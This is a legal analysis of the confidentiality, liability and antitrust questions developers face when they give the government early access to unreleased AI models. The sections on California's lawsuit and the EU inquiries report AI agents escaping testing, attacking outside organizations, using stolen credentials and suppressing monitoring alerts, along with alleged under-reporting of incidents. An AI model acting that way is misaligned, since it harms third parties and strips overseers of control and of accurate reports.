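The Trade Secrets Act protects a developer whether or not it has signed an agreement. The Act binds federal officers and employees and a few others, such as people acting for the Federal Housing Finance Agency, according to the text in the Commerce Department's *Disclosure of confidential information generally*. An employee who reveals protected information without legal authority faces a fine and up to a year in prison, and must lose the job. Protected information includes a company's trade secrets, "processes, operations, style of work, or apparatus", according to the copy of the statute kept by TRAC, a research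 group that tracks federal law enforcement.

The Act also covers information an official gets through "any examination or investigation" by an agency. Read literally, this could include what CAISI learns from its own tests. Judge Croake refused to apply the Act to the hearing-aid scores, but his point that others could run the same tests doesn't hold for an unreleased model.

The Act has several weaknesses as a promise to developers. It forbids only disclosures that no law authorizes, so a statute or valid regulation that permits publication removes the protection. It also doesn't restrict how officials use information inside the government, as the Supreme Court made clear in *Monsanto*. Only prosecutors can enforce the Act, and the Court held in *Chrysler Corp. v. Brown* that companies have no right to sue under it. A company can bring a reverse-FOIA suit to stop a planned release, but that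 doesn't help once information has leaked.

### Protected Critical Infrastructure Information

Congress created the Protected Critical Infrastructure Information (PCII) program in 2002 to encourage companies to tell the government about weaknesses in power grids, water systems and other vital services. It covers information about critical infrastructure security that isn't customarily public. To get protection, a company voluntarily submits the information to the program's office in the Department of Homeland Security, with a written statement that it expects protection under the law. The office treats the submission as protected while deciding whether it qualifies.

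Qualifying information is exempt from FOIA and from state and local records laws. If the company submitted it in good faith, nobody may use it directly in a civil lawsuit without the company's written consent. A federal employee who knowingly discloses it without authorization can go to prison for up to a year and must lose their job. Protection has no fixed end date, but the office can withdraw it, for example if it finds that the information was already public. The law gives companies no right to sue over a breach.

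If an unreleased model finds a flaw in the software that controls a city's water treatment plant, the developer's report of that flaw should qualify. A report that the model can guide a novice through producing a pathogen probably wouldn't, because it isn't about the security of infrastructure. The model's weights fit even less well. A developer might argue that a model is critical infrastructure once hospitals and banks depend on it, but nobody depends on an unreleased model.

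The program is most useful as a backup for the 2015 Act because, unlike the Act, it doesn't expire. If the Act lapsed on December 11, a developer could still report the water-plant flaw to PCII on December 12. The developer would have to send the report to Homeland Security, because a copy emailed only to CAISI wouldn't enter the program.

### Defense production and export controls

Two other laws protect information that companies give the government under particular legal powers. They would matter most if pre-release consultation stopped being voluntary.

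The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president direct private industry for national defense and demand information from it. President Biden used it in October 2023 to require developers of the largest models to report on their training and safety tests, and President Trump revoked that order in January 2025. Under section 705(d), the government may not disclose information it obtains under that section if the company has asked for confidential treatment, unless the president decides that secrecy would be against the interest of national defense. Anyone who willfully breaks this rule faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The rule covers contractors, which makes it broader than the Trade Secrets Act.

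The clause doesn't protect a company that volunteers the same information. So a developer that answers a formal demand and requests confidential treatment could have a firmer guarantee of secrecy than one that cooperates without being asked. Section 705 is also one of the parts of the Act that expire unless Congress renews them.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 protects information that the Commerce Department obtains while running export controls. This includes license applications, questions about whether a product needs a license, and evidence from investigations. The department must withhold this information from the public indefinitely unless the secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest.

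A developer would have this protection if it asked Commerce whether it could send weights to a laboratory abroad. The correspondence over the June 2026 controls on Anthropic's models should also qualify. A voluntary test by CAISI doesn't qualify merely because CAISI is part of the same department. If CAISI passed a finding to export officials for an investigation, their copy might be protected from public disclosure, but the developer would then have to deal with the investigation. Congress also exempted most decisions under this law from review under the Administrative Procedure Act, so the developer might be unable to bring the usual suit to stop a disclosure.

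### Leaks, contractors and thieves

The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the access window gives the government a copy of an unreleased frontier model, and calls strong safeguards critical. Protecting the model depends as much on how many people have access as on the security of the building. CAISI shares its evaluations with experts from other agencies, and agencies often rely on contractors and university-run research centers. Carnegie Mellon, for example, runs the platform that receives some of GOLD EAGLE's vulnerability reports.

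Contractors and university staff aren't normally federal employees, so the Trade Secrets Act probably doesn't apply to them. The PCII program deals with this by requiring contractors to accept its rules before they see protected information. In other programs, the developer's protection depends on what the contractor has signed. Federal procurement rules have long required companies that advise the government to sign a confidentiality agreement with any business whose proprietary information they see. A developer should ask for that agreement before it grants access, so that it can sue the contractor for a breach.

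A developer could also sue a contractor or a thief under the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, which allows damages and court orders against people who misuse trade secrets. That law doesn't apply to lawful activity by the government. A company can sometimes claim money from the United States under the Federal Tort Claims Act for wrongs committed by federal employees. In *Jerome Stevens Pharmaceuticals v. FDA* (2005), the D.C. Circuit let a drug company pursue such a claim after the FDA posted its trade secrets on the internet. The Tort Claims Act doesn't cover independent contractors, so the developer would have to find out who leaked the information to know whom to sue.

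The access logs that the framework reportedly requires would help with that and would deter some insiders, but they can't stop an engineer from memorizing the main steps of a training recipe. Weights are easier to monitor in one respect, because the files are so large that a mass transfer is noticeable.

A developer can avoid some of the risk by keeping the weights on its own servers and letting officials query the model there. Under an agreement, CAISI and OpenMined are also studying ways to run an evaluation while the model, the data or the test questions stay confidential. If this works for frontier models, CAISI could test a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. This is still a research project, and the methods wouldn't keep the results secret.

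### Does classification help?

Classification brings the strongest penalties. The Espionage Act applies to contractors and outsiders as well as officials, and some leaks of national defense information carry up to ten years in prison. People who handle classified information also need security clearances and secure storage, and Exemption 1 protects the information from records requests, usually for up to 25 years.

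The developer also risks losing control over the information. Suppose the NSA finds that a model can shut down a power station through a particular series of steps, and classifies the details. Only employees with clearances could read the report, and the engineers who train the model's safeguards might not have them. The company would know its model was dangerous but couldn't explain the problem to the people who could fix it, let alone to customers. An open-weight developer would be in an even worse position, since it couldn't warn the people who download the model and might need to protect themselves.

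Under Executive Order 13526, the government may classify only information that it owns, produces or controls, so a developer's own test results generally remain the developer's to use. Information about the design of nuclear weapons is an exception, because the Atomic Energy Act treats it as secret from the moment it is created, even if a private company creates it. A developer can reduce the risk of confusion by keeping dated records of what it knew before a classified test. It can also ask officials to agree in advance to provide an unclassified summary that its engineers can use.

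### Could a broken promise be a taking?

The Constitution requires the government to pay compensation when it takes private property for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property of this kind. Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) health and safety data in order to register its pesticides, and objected when the agency planned to disclose the data and use it to assess competitors' products. Congress had changed the rules over the years, so the answer depended on when Monsanto had submitted each piece of data:

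- **Before October 22, 1972**, the pesticide law didn't address how the EPA could use or disclose the data. Without an express promise, Monsanto had no reasonable expectation of secrecy, and the Trade Secrets Act didn't create one.
- **From then until September 30, 1978**, companies could mark their trade secrets, and the law explicitly guaranteed confidentiality and exclusive use. Monsanto could reasonably rely on this when it invested in the data, so breaking the guarantee could be a taking.
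- **After September 1978**, the law told companies how the EPA might use and disclose their data. Monsanto knew the terms and accepted them in exchange for the right to sell its products.

A developer's claim would therefore depend on how specific the government's promise was. The ban on disclosure in the CRADA statute is quite close to the guarantee that helped Monsanto. The executive order offers weaker support for a claim, because "appropriate" nondisclosure requirements could mean almost anything and section 5(c) contains a warning to companies not to rely on the order in court. A clear promise in a CAISI memorandum would fall in between. The developer could argue that it handed over its secrets because of that promise, but the government would answer that no reasonable company relies on a document that both sides know isn't binding.

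*Monsanto* also fits some breaches better than others, because it concerned an agency's deliberate decision. If an employee leaked a model against orders, or a foreign spy stole it, a court would probably not treat the loss as a taking, because the government hadn't decided to use or disclose the property. The remedy is money, and the Court wouldn't block the EPA's plans when Monsanto could seek compensation afterward.

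Money is a poor remedy for leaked weights, though it might be enough for a leaked customer list. The developer would first have to prove that the leak came from the government rather than from its own staff or a trusted partner, which would be easier if each recipient had a slightly different copy. The developer would then have to prove what the secret was worth. Suppose a company spends $500 million training a model that should lead the market for four months. A court could consider the training cost, the lost profits or the price a buyer would have paid, and these could differ by hundreds of millions of dollars. By the time the court decided, the model might be obsolete, and a smaller company might be bankrupt.

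Compensating the developer also does nothing for a hospital that someone attacks with the stolen model. This matters even if the developer planned to publish the model's weights. If the government leaked an open-weight model on June 20, ahead of a planned July 1 release, the company would lose only eleven days and could claim little. But if the leaked copy had its safeguards removed for testing, the company might never have planned to release that version, and most of the harm would fall on other people.

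| Promise | Coverage | Duration | Developer's remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | Access to covered models, on "appropriate" terms | Until a president changes it | None under the order |
| CRADA | The partner's secrets, and joint results if the laboratory agrees | No end date for the partner's secrets; usually up to 5 years for results | Possible damages for breach of contract; perhaps compensation for a taking |
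| CAISI memorandum | Confidentiality terms not public | Not public | Probably none for breach, but useful as evidence |
| Trade Secrets Act | Company secrets known to federal employees | While the information stays secret | Prosecution by the government; a reverse-FOIA suit before release |
| PCII program | Voluntary reports on the security of critical infrastructure | No fixed end | Prosecution by the government; no right to sue under the program |
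| Defense Production Act | Information obtained under section 705, if the company requests secrecy | Until the president lifts it | Prosecution by the government |
| Export Control Reform Act | Information from licensing, enforcement and related work | Until the secretary finds release in the national interest | Limited, since most decisions are exempt from the usual court review |
| Classification | Information the government owns, produces or controls | Usually up to 25 years | Prosecution by the government; the developer can't lift the secrecy |

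## Can a disclosure be used against the developer?

A promise of secrecy keeps a developer's report from the public, but an official may still be able to act on the report, and a judge may still be able to order the developer to give its own copy to an opponent in a lawsuit. Developers that ask for "protection" from these consequences may mean immunity for sharing, which bars lawsuits over telling the government about a hazard, or immunity for harm, which bars lawsuits over the injuries the hazard causes.

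Suppose a developer warns officials in March about its model's hacking ability and releases the model in May. In July, an attacker uses it against a hospital. The hospital would sue over the release rather than the warning, so only immunity from liability for harm the model causes would block the suit.

A few US laws give companies immunity from lawsuits over sharing information, including the 2015 Act, which covers cyber threat indicators. Immunity from lawsuits over harm is rarer, and Congress has sometimes required something in return. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 shielded vaccine makers from many lawsuits, but also set up a fund for injured people and paid for it with a tax on each dose. Congress has passed nothing similar for AI developers.

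### What can a regulator do with a disclosure?

No general rule stops a US agency from acting on information a company volunteers. The limits come from particular statutes, such as the 2015 Act, or from an agreement. CAISI could promise in a testing agreement not to pass findings to enforcement officials, but the promise wouldn't bind a state attorney general who hasn't signed it. It may not be enforceable against CAISI either if the agreement is a nonbinding memorandum.

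An agency can also use a report without citing it. Suppose CAISI tells another agency about a failed safety test. That agency can use its own legal powers to demand the developer's test logs, then build a case from the logs alone. A ban on using the report as evidence wouldn't prevent this unless it also covered whatever officials found because of the report. Criminal law gives witnesses that broader protection. The Supreme Court held in 1972 that when the government forces a witness to give self-incriminating testimony, prosecutors can't use the testimony or anything they derive from it. But corporations have no privilege against self-incrimination, so a developer would need a statute or an agreement to get the same protection.

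A confidential report would be especially useful to an agency that polices deceptive advertising, such as the Federal Trade Commission. If a developer advertised that its model reliably refused to write malicious software but told CAISI that the refusals often failed, the report would suggest that the developer knew its advertisement was false.

### The knowledge problem

Private plaintiffs can demand a company's documents only after they sue, through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. In federal court, each side can obtain unprivileged material that is relevant and proportionate to the case, even if it wouldn't be admissible at trial. If a document is commercially sensitive, a judge will usually restrict who may see it rather than excuse the company from producing it.

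The hospital's lawyers could therefore ask for the March report, along with the test logs and staff messages behind it. If a statute kept the report out of the lawsuit, they could still seek the same facts in other documents and by questioning engineers under oath. The PCII program, for example, bars direct use of a company's submission but not use of the same facts obtained elsewhere.

Once the lawyers had the report, they could probably put it before a jury. Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning statements made outside court and offered to prove that their contents are true. But a company usually can't use that rule to keep out its own statements when an opponent offers them.

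The report would help the hospital show negligence, which depends partly on whether the developer could have foreseen the harm and took reasonable care to prevent it. It wouldn't settle the case, because the developer might have added good safeguards between March and May, and the hospital would still have to show that the model contributed to an attack that a criminal carried out. The developer might also offer the report in its defense, as evidence that it tested carefully and warned the authorities.

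Knowledge matters even more for punitive damages, which punish a defendant rather than compensate a victim. In California, a plaintiff can win them by proving, with clear and convincing evidence, that a company acted despicably and with "willful and conscious disregard" for other people's safety. In the classic example, *Grimshaw v. Ford Motor Co.* (1981), the plaintiffs showed that Ford's own crash tests had revealed the danger of the Pinto's fuel tank and that inexpensive changes would have reduced it. The jury awarded $125 million in punitive damages, the trial judge cut that to $3.5 million, and an appeals court upheld the reduced award.

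Ford's legal trouble came from selling a car it knew was dangerous. A developer likewise creates most of its legal exposure by releasing a model with a hazard it knows about and hasn't fixed, whether or not it tells the government. It could avoid having any record of the hazard only by testing less, which the law discourages to some extent because a company can be negligent for failing to discover a danger that a careful company would have found.

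Plaintiffs already cite warnings when they sue AI developers. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The Florida Attorney General's Office accuses them of having "disregarded repeated warnings from experts both inside and outside the company".

A developer can't safely delete a damaging finding either. Once a company reasonably expects a lawsuit, it must preserve relevant evidence. OpenAI announced the intrusion into Hugging Face on July 21. Two weeks later, 15 state attorneys general had told the company to keep everything related to the intrusion, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026).

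### Should a developer share its lawyers' advice?

After an AI agent breaks into another company's network, the developer's lawyers may write a memo on whether the developer has broken the law. Attorney-client privilege normally lets the developer withhold that memo from an opponent. The privilege doesn't protect the underlying facts, as the Supreme Court explained in *Upjohn Co. v. United States* (1981), so the opponent could still obtain the agent's activity logs.

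A developer that voluntarily shows the memo to an agency may lose the privilege against everyone else. Companies have asked courts to recognize "selective waiver", which would let them share a document with the government but still withhold it from private plaintiffs. The Eighth Circuit accepted the idea in *Diversified Industries v. Meredith* (1978) because it worried that companies would otherwise stop hiring outside lawyers to investigate wrongdoing.

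Most federal appeals courts that have considered selective waiver have rejected it. The D.C. Circuit did so in 1981, reasoning that a company shouldn't be able to choose which of its opponents may see a privileged document. A confidentiality agreement might not prevent a waiver. The Ninth Circuit, which covers California, found a waiver in *In re Pacific Pictures* (2012) even though prosecutors had promised not to pass the documents to private parties. A California appeals court reached a similar result in *McKesson HBOC v. Superior Court* (2004). The Second Circuit, however, declined in 1993 to adopt a rule denying protection in every case.

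The committee that drafted Federal Rule of Evidence 502 considered a selective-waiver provision but dropped it. Under the rule Congress enacted in 2008, a company that intentionally shows a privileged document to a federal agency loses the privilege for other documents only if they concern the same subject and a judge decides that fairness requires considering them together.

Congress has made an exception for banks, which can give privileged material to their regulators without waiving the privilege against others. The 2015 Act gives similar protection to cyber threat indicators. Most of what a developer tells CAISI falls outside both laws, so the developer would be wise to share test results and factual descriptions but withhold its lawyers' assessment of them.

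### How far does California's case rest on OpenAI's disclosures?

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in state court in San Francisco, alleging that it tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards and misled the public about how safely it worked. He is suing under California's Unfair Competition Law and for public nuisance, meaning interference with rights that a community shares. According to *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a summary on the forum LessWrong, Bonta also treats AI agents' use of impersonation and stolen credentials as deceptive conduct by the company. He wants the court to order changes at OpenAI, take any profits from the alleged violations, and impose civil penalties of $2,500 per violation on each defendant.

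Bonta isn't suing OpenAI for sharing information, so immunity for sharing would be no defense. But much of his evidence comes from what OpenAI has disclosed. The California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* says the company "recently admitted" to the office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports his allegation that OpenAI had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents.

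Other allegations draw on OpenAI's publications. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta cited the company's October disclosure that agents inside OpenAI could suppress monitoring alerts, as well as a later research report on the difficulty of supervising more capable models. *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (Headwaters Wire, 2026) reports that he also accuses OpenAI of failing to provide the continuous monitoring described in its Preparedness Framework, its published policy on dangerous capabilities.

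| Allegation | Main source of the information |
|---|---|
| Agents attacked Hugging Face in July | Hugging Face, which alerted OpenAI; then OpenAI's public reports |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times | OpenAI's statement to the attorney general |
| Agents could suppress monitoring alerts | OpenAI's October disclosure |
| More capable models are harder to supervise | OpenAI's research report |
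| OpenAI didn't monitor its models as promised | OpenAI's published policy, compared with its alleged conduct |

None of this information came from a confidential report to CAISI or the NSA. OpenAI published most of it, and the figure of 80 probably came from the investigation Bonta had announced in September. The central incident would have been hard to hide, because Hugging Face discovered the attack before OpenAI did. The case is therefore weak evidence that pre-release consultation leads to lawsuits, but it shows that an attorney general will use a developer's candid statements against the developer.

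The difference between the two incident counts may hurt OpenAI more than either count alone. If OpenAI had published all of the incidents, Bonta would have had more evidence of dangerous testing but less reason to say that the company had misled people. OpenAI might answer that the counts use different definitions. A developer that reports hazards confidentially could face the same accusation if its public statements are much more reassuring than those reports.

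Bonta also faults OpenAI for saying too little, alleging that it answered his subpoenas with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. OpenAI disputes that it has been uncooperative. In a statement quoted in Smalley's *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (2026), the company pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, and its notices to affected organizations. It said the suit singled it out over a problem every major AI lab had identified.

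Four nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX four days before Bonta filed his suit. They could not issue subpoenas before suing. In the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), they cite news reports that AI agents tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. If the case reaches discovery, the nonprofits could ask for what the five companies told federal testers, subject to any privilege or statutory protection.

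### The European Commission's inquiries

The European Commission, which enforces the European Union's AI Act, is looking into incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed. OpenAI announced the Hugging Face breach in July, and Anthropic said that Claude had reached the internet during testing and attacked three organizations. Stanciuc (*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, 2026) cites a Bloomberg report that formal investigations could open in December or be delayed until January.

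The Commission has officially gone less far. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technological sovereignty, had said in October that the requests concerned security, external evaluation and the monitoring of model use. The Commission's AI Office sent the requests after deciding that the documents the companies had volunteered were insufficient, according to a Euronews report summarized in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026).

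The inquiries thus depend heavily on the companies' disclosures at this stage. Officials learned where to look from the public announcements, and the replies will help them decide whether to go further. EU confidentiality rules may keep those replies from the public, but the Commission requested them to enforce the law. It can also fine a company under the AI Act for incomplete or misleading answers, so a developer can't reduce its risk by answering vaguely.

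The companies have a legal defense that doesn't depend on secrecy. The AI Act excludes research, testing and development before a model reaches the market, and both incidents happened during testing. Stanciuc notes that legal experts questioned the Act's reach for this reason. Bloomberg's sources said the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exclusion doesn't cover "testing in real-world conditions", but that phrase describes a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, so it fits an accidental escape poorly. If the Commission finds a violation, it can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales.

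### Proposals for a wider shield

Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, proposed the Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act of 2025, which would give AI developers a form of immunity for harm when professionals such as doctors, lawyers and engineers use their products to serve clients. If a model gave a doctor the wrong dose for a patient, the patient could still sue the doctor but generally couldn't sue the developer.

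To qualify for the protection, the developer would have to publish documents describing how the model works, how the developer intends it to behave, and its known limits and failures. It could black out trade secrets unrelated to safety. It would have to update the documents within 30 days of releasing a new version or discovering an important new failure. The developer would lose the protection if it had acted recklessly or fraudulently.

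The RISE Act would do little to protect developers who consult the government before a release. Developers would get immunity only if they disclosed information about the model to the public, so a confidential report to CAISI wouldn't qualify. The immunity also wouldn't apply to the hospital's lawsuit, because the attacker wasn't a professional serving a client.

Under a broader law, any developer that reported a hazard to the government before release could be immune from liability for harm. Supporters could argue that officials would learn about more hazards, and sooner. The main objection is that a developer could report a hazard, release the model anyway and leave the victims to pay. Executive Order 14409 creates no licensing requirement, so it might give officials who received the report no power to insist on a repair.

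An example shows how much the design of a shield matters. Suppose a flaw will cause $50 million in harm unless the developer spends $20 million to repair it. If the developer says nothing, the victims have a 20% chance of winning full compensation, so the developer expects to pay $10 million. If the developer reports the flaw and the victims can use the report in court, their chance rises to 60% and the expected payment to $30 million.

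| Legal rule | Cost of silence without repair | Cost of reporting without repair | Cost of reporting and repairing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million |
| Immunity for everyone who reports | $10 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Court can't consider the report | $10 million | $10 million | $20 million |
| Immunity only for those who report and repair | $10 million | $30 million | $20 million |

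Under all four rules, a developer that cares only about these costs leaves the flaw in place. Full immunity gets the government its report but removes the last financial reason to repair. Immunity only for developers who report and repair creates better incentives, but silence still costs less. Combining that rule with an additional expected penalty of $15 million for concealment would raise the cost of silence to $25 million and make reporting and repairing the cheapest choice. Real developers also care about their reputations and customers, so some would make the repair anyway.

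### Narrower alternatives

Congress could limit the use of a developer's report in court without excusing the developer from liability for harm. It has done something similar for dangerous roads. States worried that if they listed hazardous locations to get federal money for repairs, crash victims would use the lists to sue them. In 1987 Congress barred plaintiffs from using information that states compile for this purpose. The Supreme Court upheld the law in *Pierce County v. Guillen* (2003) but read it narrowly, so an accident report that police collected for their own purposes wasn't protected merely because road officials later obtained a copy.

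A similar rule for AI would keep a developer's report to CAISI out of the hospital's lawsuit but let the hospital use evidence that existed independently of the report, such as the developer's ordinary test logs. The developer could then write a clear summary for the government without hurting its position in the lawsuit. Some accident-reporting schemes in aviation and medicine also limit the use of reports in this way.

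When companies were preparing their computers for the year 2000, Congress passed one law to protect what they disclosed and another to limit their liability for computer failures. The first, in 1998, generally prevented plaintiffs from using a company's statements about its readiness to prove that those statements were true, because Congress wanted companies to share what they knew. The second, in 1999, gave companies time to fix a problem before a lawsuit could proceed.

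Protection could also depend on reporting and fixing problems promptly, as it does under the EPA's audit policy. A company that finds its own environmental violation can avoid the punitive part of a federal fine if it reports the violation within 21 days and corrects it, normally within 60. The EPA can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. The policy excludes repeat violations and those that cause serious harm, and it doesn't stop private lawsuits.

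An AI version would need a workable definition of "repair". A developer can patch a software flaw but may only be able to reduce the chance that a model helps someone make a pathogen. Officials could require a particular result on a second test, or accept a delayed release while the developer improves its safeguards. For an open-weight model, the deadline would have to fall before the developer publishes the weights.

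## May rival developers coordinate over a release without breaking antitrust law?

A developer that delays a release to fix a hazard may lose customers to a rival that doesn't wait. Rivals could avoid this by agreeing to wait together, or to all give the government more time with their models than the 30 days in Executive Order 14409. But antitrust law exists largely to stop competitors from making agreements like these, because customers usually do better when companies compete.

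### The per se test and the rule of reason

Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". It applies only when separate parties agree. The agreement doesn't have to be written, and a court can infer one from meetings, messages and conduct that would make little sense without it. A company that delays a model for its own reasons hasn't agreed with anyone, even if it hopes its rivals will follow.

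Taken literally, section 1 would ban almost every business contract, so courts apply it only to unreasonable restraints. They judge most agreements under the rule of reason, which weighs the benefits to competition against the harms. The plaintiff must show that the agreement harmed competition, for example by raising prices or reducing quality. The companies can then explain how it helped competition, and the plaintiff can reply that a milder restriction would have achieved the same benefits. These cases depend on detailed evidence about the market and can take years.

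A few kinds of agreement, of which price-fixing is the best known, are illegal per se, meaning a court condemns them without hearing any justification. Agreements between competitors to limit output usually fall into the same category because, as the Supreme Court put it in *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984), "the probability that these practices are anticompetitive is so high". But the Court made an exception in that case. It applied the rule of reason to a limit on televised college football games because a sports league can't exist unless its teams agree on some rules, though it still struck down the limit.

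Private plaintiffs who win can recover three times their losses. Suppose three developers illegally delay their models, and a court finds that the delay cost 10 million subscribers $5 each. The loss is $50 million, so the award is $150 million, and the plaintiffs could collect all of it from any one of the three.

### Consulting the government alone

If OpenAI shows the NSA a model and Google does the same a week later, the two companies have not made an agreement with each other. Section 1 of the Sherman Act therefore poses little risk to the kind of consultation that the executive order describes. This is true even if both companies delay their releases after hearing the same advice, as long as each decides independently.

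The risk grows if officials carry messages between developers. Suppose OpenAI tells the NSA that it will hold its model for 90 days, but only if Google does too. The NSA passes this on, and Google accepts on the same condition. A court could find that the two companies had made an agreement through the agency. Toys "R" Us lost a case with a similar structure in 2000. It had persuaded toymakers one by one to restrict what they sold to discount warehouse clubs, and each had agreed on the understanding that the others would too.

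Encouragement from officials isn't a reliable defense. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies had bought surplus gasoline to support prices, and argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court held that informal approval gave them no immunity, because Congress had specified how immunity could be obtained. A developer is safer if it receives the government's request separately and replies without learning what its rivals said.

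### Exchanging hazard findings

Courts normally judge exchanges of information under the rule of reason, and technical findings are among the less legally risky things to exchange. If Anthropic tells Google that a particular prompt defeats the safeguards on both companies' models, each can fix its own model, making both products safer for customers. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) lists other useful forms of cooperation, such as testing each other's models, reporting accidents and near misses, and pooling computing power for safety tests.

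However, a hazard finding can reveal commercially useful information. Suppose Anthropic tells Google in May that its unreleased model can break into bank networks and that the repair will take until September. Google now knows what Anthropic is building and that it won't have to compete with that model over the summer. It might slow its own work or keep its prices up without having promised Anthropic anything, and a plaintiff could argue that the exchange of information was the cause. Anthropic could reduce the risk by leaving out its schedule and anything else Google doesn't need for its own repair. It could also report through an intermediary that removes those details.

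The antitrust clause in the 2015 Act already protects some exchanges about threats to computer systems, but not those about biological dangers.

Acting together on shared information can create more legal risk than sharing it. In distillation attacks, for example, Chinese labs have trained their models on answers from American ones. American developers could compare the suspicious accounts and patterns of questions they have seen. Each company could then decide for itself whether to block an account, which looks like ordinary security work. But if they all agree to cut off the same customer, a court may treat the agreement as a group boycott, and some boycotts are illegal per se.

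### Agreeing to wait

Suppose OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all plan to release models on July 1, and officials want to test them until August 30. A company that waits alone loses two months of sales to its rivals. If all three promise to wait, none loses sales to the others, but customers get the new models two months late. The promise works because it removes the competitive pressure to release, and a court might treat it as an agreement to limit output for the same reason.

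Fear of antitrust law could keep developers from giving the government more time even when they are willing to. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues that this fear would probably stop companies from jointly offering more than 30 days, or jointly letting officials test models earlier in training.

The antitrust risk depends on how the agreement is designed. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) examines a scheme proposed by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer pauses work on it and notifies the other developers, who pause work on similar models until they have dealt with the danger. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, perhaps under public pressure, there is little antitrust risk. If the companies sign a formal agreement,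 they risk having it condemned as illegal per se. An intermediate version, in which each company signs a separate contract with a shared auditor, is easier to defend, but one company's failed test would still hold up another company's product.

Developers can't easily make a pause both effective and legally safe. As Felstead points out, a pause works better with firm commitments, duties to notify rivals, checks on compliance and penalties for cheating, but all of these would help a plaintiff prove there was an agreement.

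The companies would have a better case if the delay were a small part of a genuine joint project, because courts apply the rule of reason to restrictions that a legitimate joint venture reasonably needs. If three developers build a shared test for biological risks and agree not to release a model until it has completed the test, the wait supports the project. A bare promise to wait 60 days supports no such project. The companies could also argue that judges have too little experience with AI safety delays to condemn them automatically. Either argument might persuade a court to use the rule of reason, but the companies would still have to justify the delay.

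### Is safety a defense?

The main obstacle is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics banned competitive bidding, so clients couldn't compare engineers' prices before choosing one. The society argued that price competition would cause poor engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had decided that competition serves the public, so the engineers couldn't defend their agreement by arguing that competition in their own field was dangerous.

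Developers who agreed to a delay would be making much the same argument as the engineers, that rivalry leads companies to cut corners, which hurts other people. Felstead suggests that a court might be more lenient because the risks of AI are catastrophic and fall largely on people who have no dealings with the companies. That might make a judge more sympathetic, but the rule of reason is a test of an agreement's effect on competition, and preventing a cyberattack isn't a benefit to competition.

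Companies can still defend an agreement on safety grounds if they connect safety to competition. Shared product standards often survive the rule of reason because they help buyers trust and compare products. Developers could similarly argue that a common safety test makes hospitals more willing to buy AI models. This argument is convincing for a published test, and perhaps for a two-week delay to complete it, but not for an open-ended pause.

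### Existing legal tools

A company unsure whether a plan is legal can describe it to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department currently intends to challenge the plan. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which also enforces antitrust law, gives similar advisory opinions. Just Security notes that both procedures often take months, while the executive order's review window lasts 30 days. The agencies can move faster. Early in the coronavirus pandemic, they promised to answer requests about public health projects within seven days of getting the information they needed. But even a favorable letter doesn't stop private plaintiffs or state attorneys general from suing.

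The National Cooperative Research and Production Act, which dates from 1984, requires courts to judge qualifying joint research under the rule of reason. Partners who notify the agencies can also limit any damages to the plaintiffs' actual losses, rather than triple that amount. The law covers experiments, prototype testing and exchanges of research information, so it could suit joint safety tests well. It is less useful to researchers who need to warn a competitor urgently and have no formal project to register. It also excludes agreements that restrict output, so it does not cover a joint delay. Felstead proposes amending it to allow temporary restrictions that demonstrably reduce risk, subject to review.

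Section 708 of the Defense Production Act offers stronger protection. It lets the president or a delegate invite companies to make a voluntary agreement that supports national defense, which the law defines broadly enough to include protecting critical infrastructure. A company that follows an approved agreement has a defense against antitrust lawsuits, including private ones. Unlike the information-gathering power in section 705, section 708 doesn't expire. The Federal Emergency Management Agency used it in 2020 to coordinate the supply of medical equipment.

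The conditions are demanding. The attorney general must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would achieve the purpose, and officials must supervise the companies' meetings and keep records. Few developers would want to go through this for a single model. But an agreement can last five years, so officials could set one up in advance and use it whenever several companies were about to release dangerous models. This is probably the best existing way for developers to delay releases together lawfully, but they can't use it without the administration's support.

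Companies may also petition the government together. The Supreme Court established this protection in *Eastern Railroad Presidents Conference v. Noerr Motor Freight* (1961), after railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt truckers. OpenAI and Google could jointly ask Congress to require a 90-day review of every powerful model, but they couldn't agree to withhold their models until Congress acted. In 1990 the Court ruled against lawyers in Washington who had used that tactic by refusing court-appointed criminal cases until the city raised their fees.

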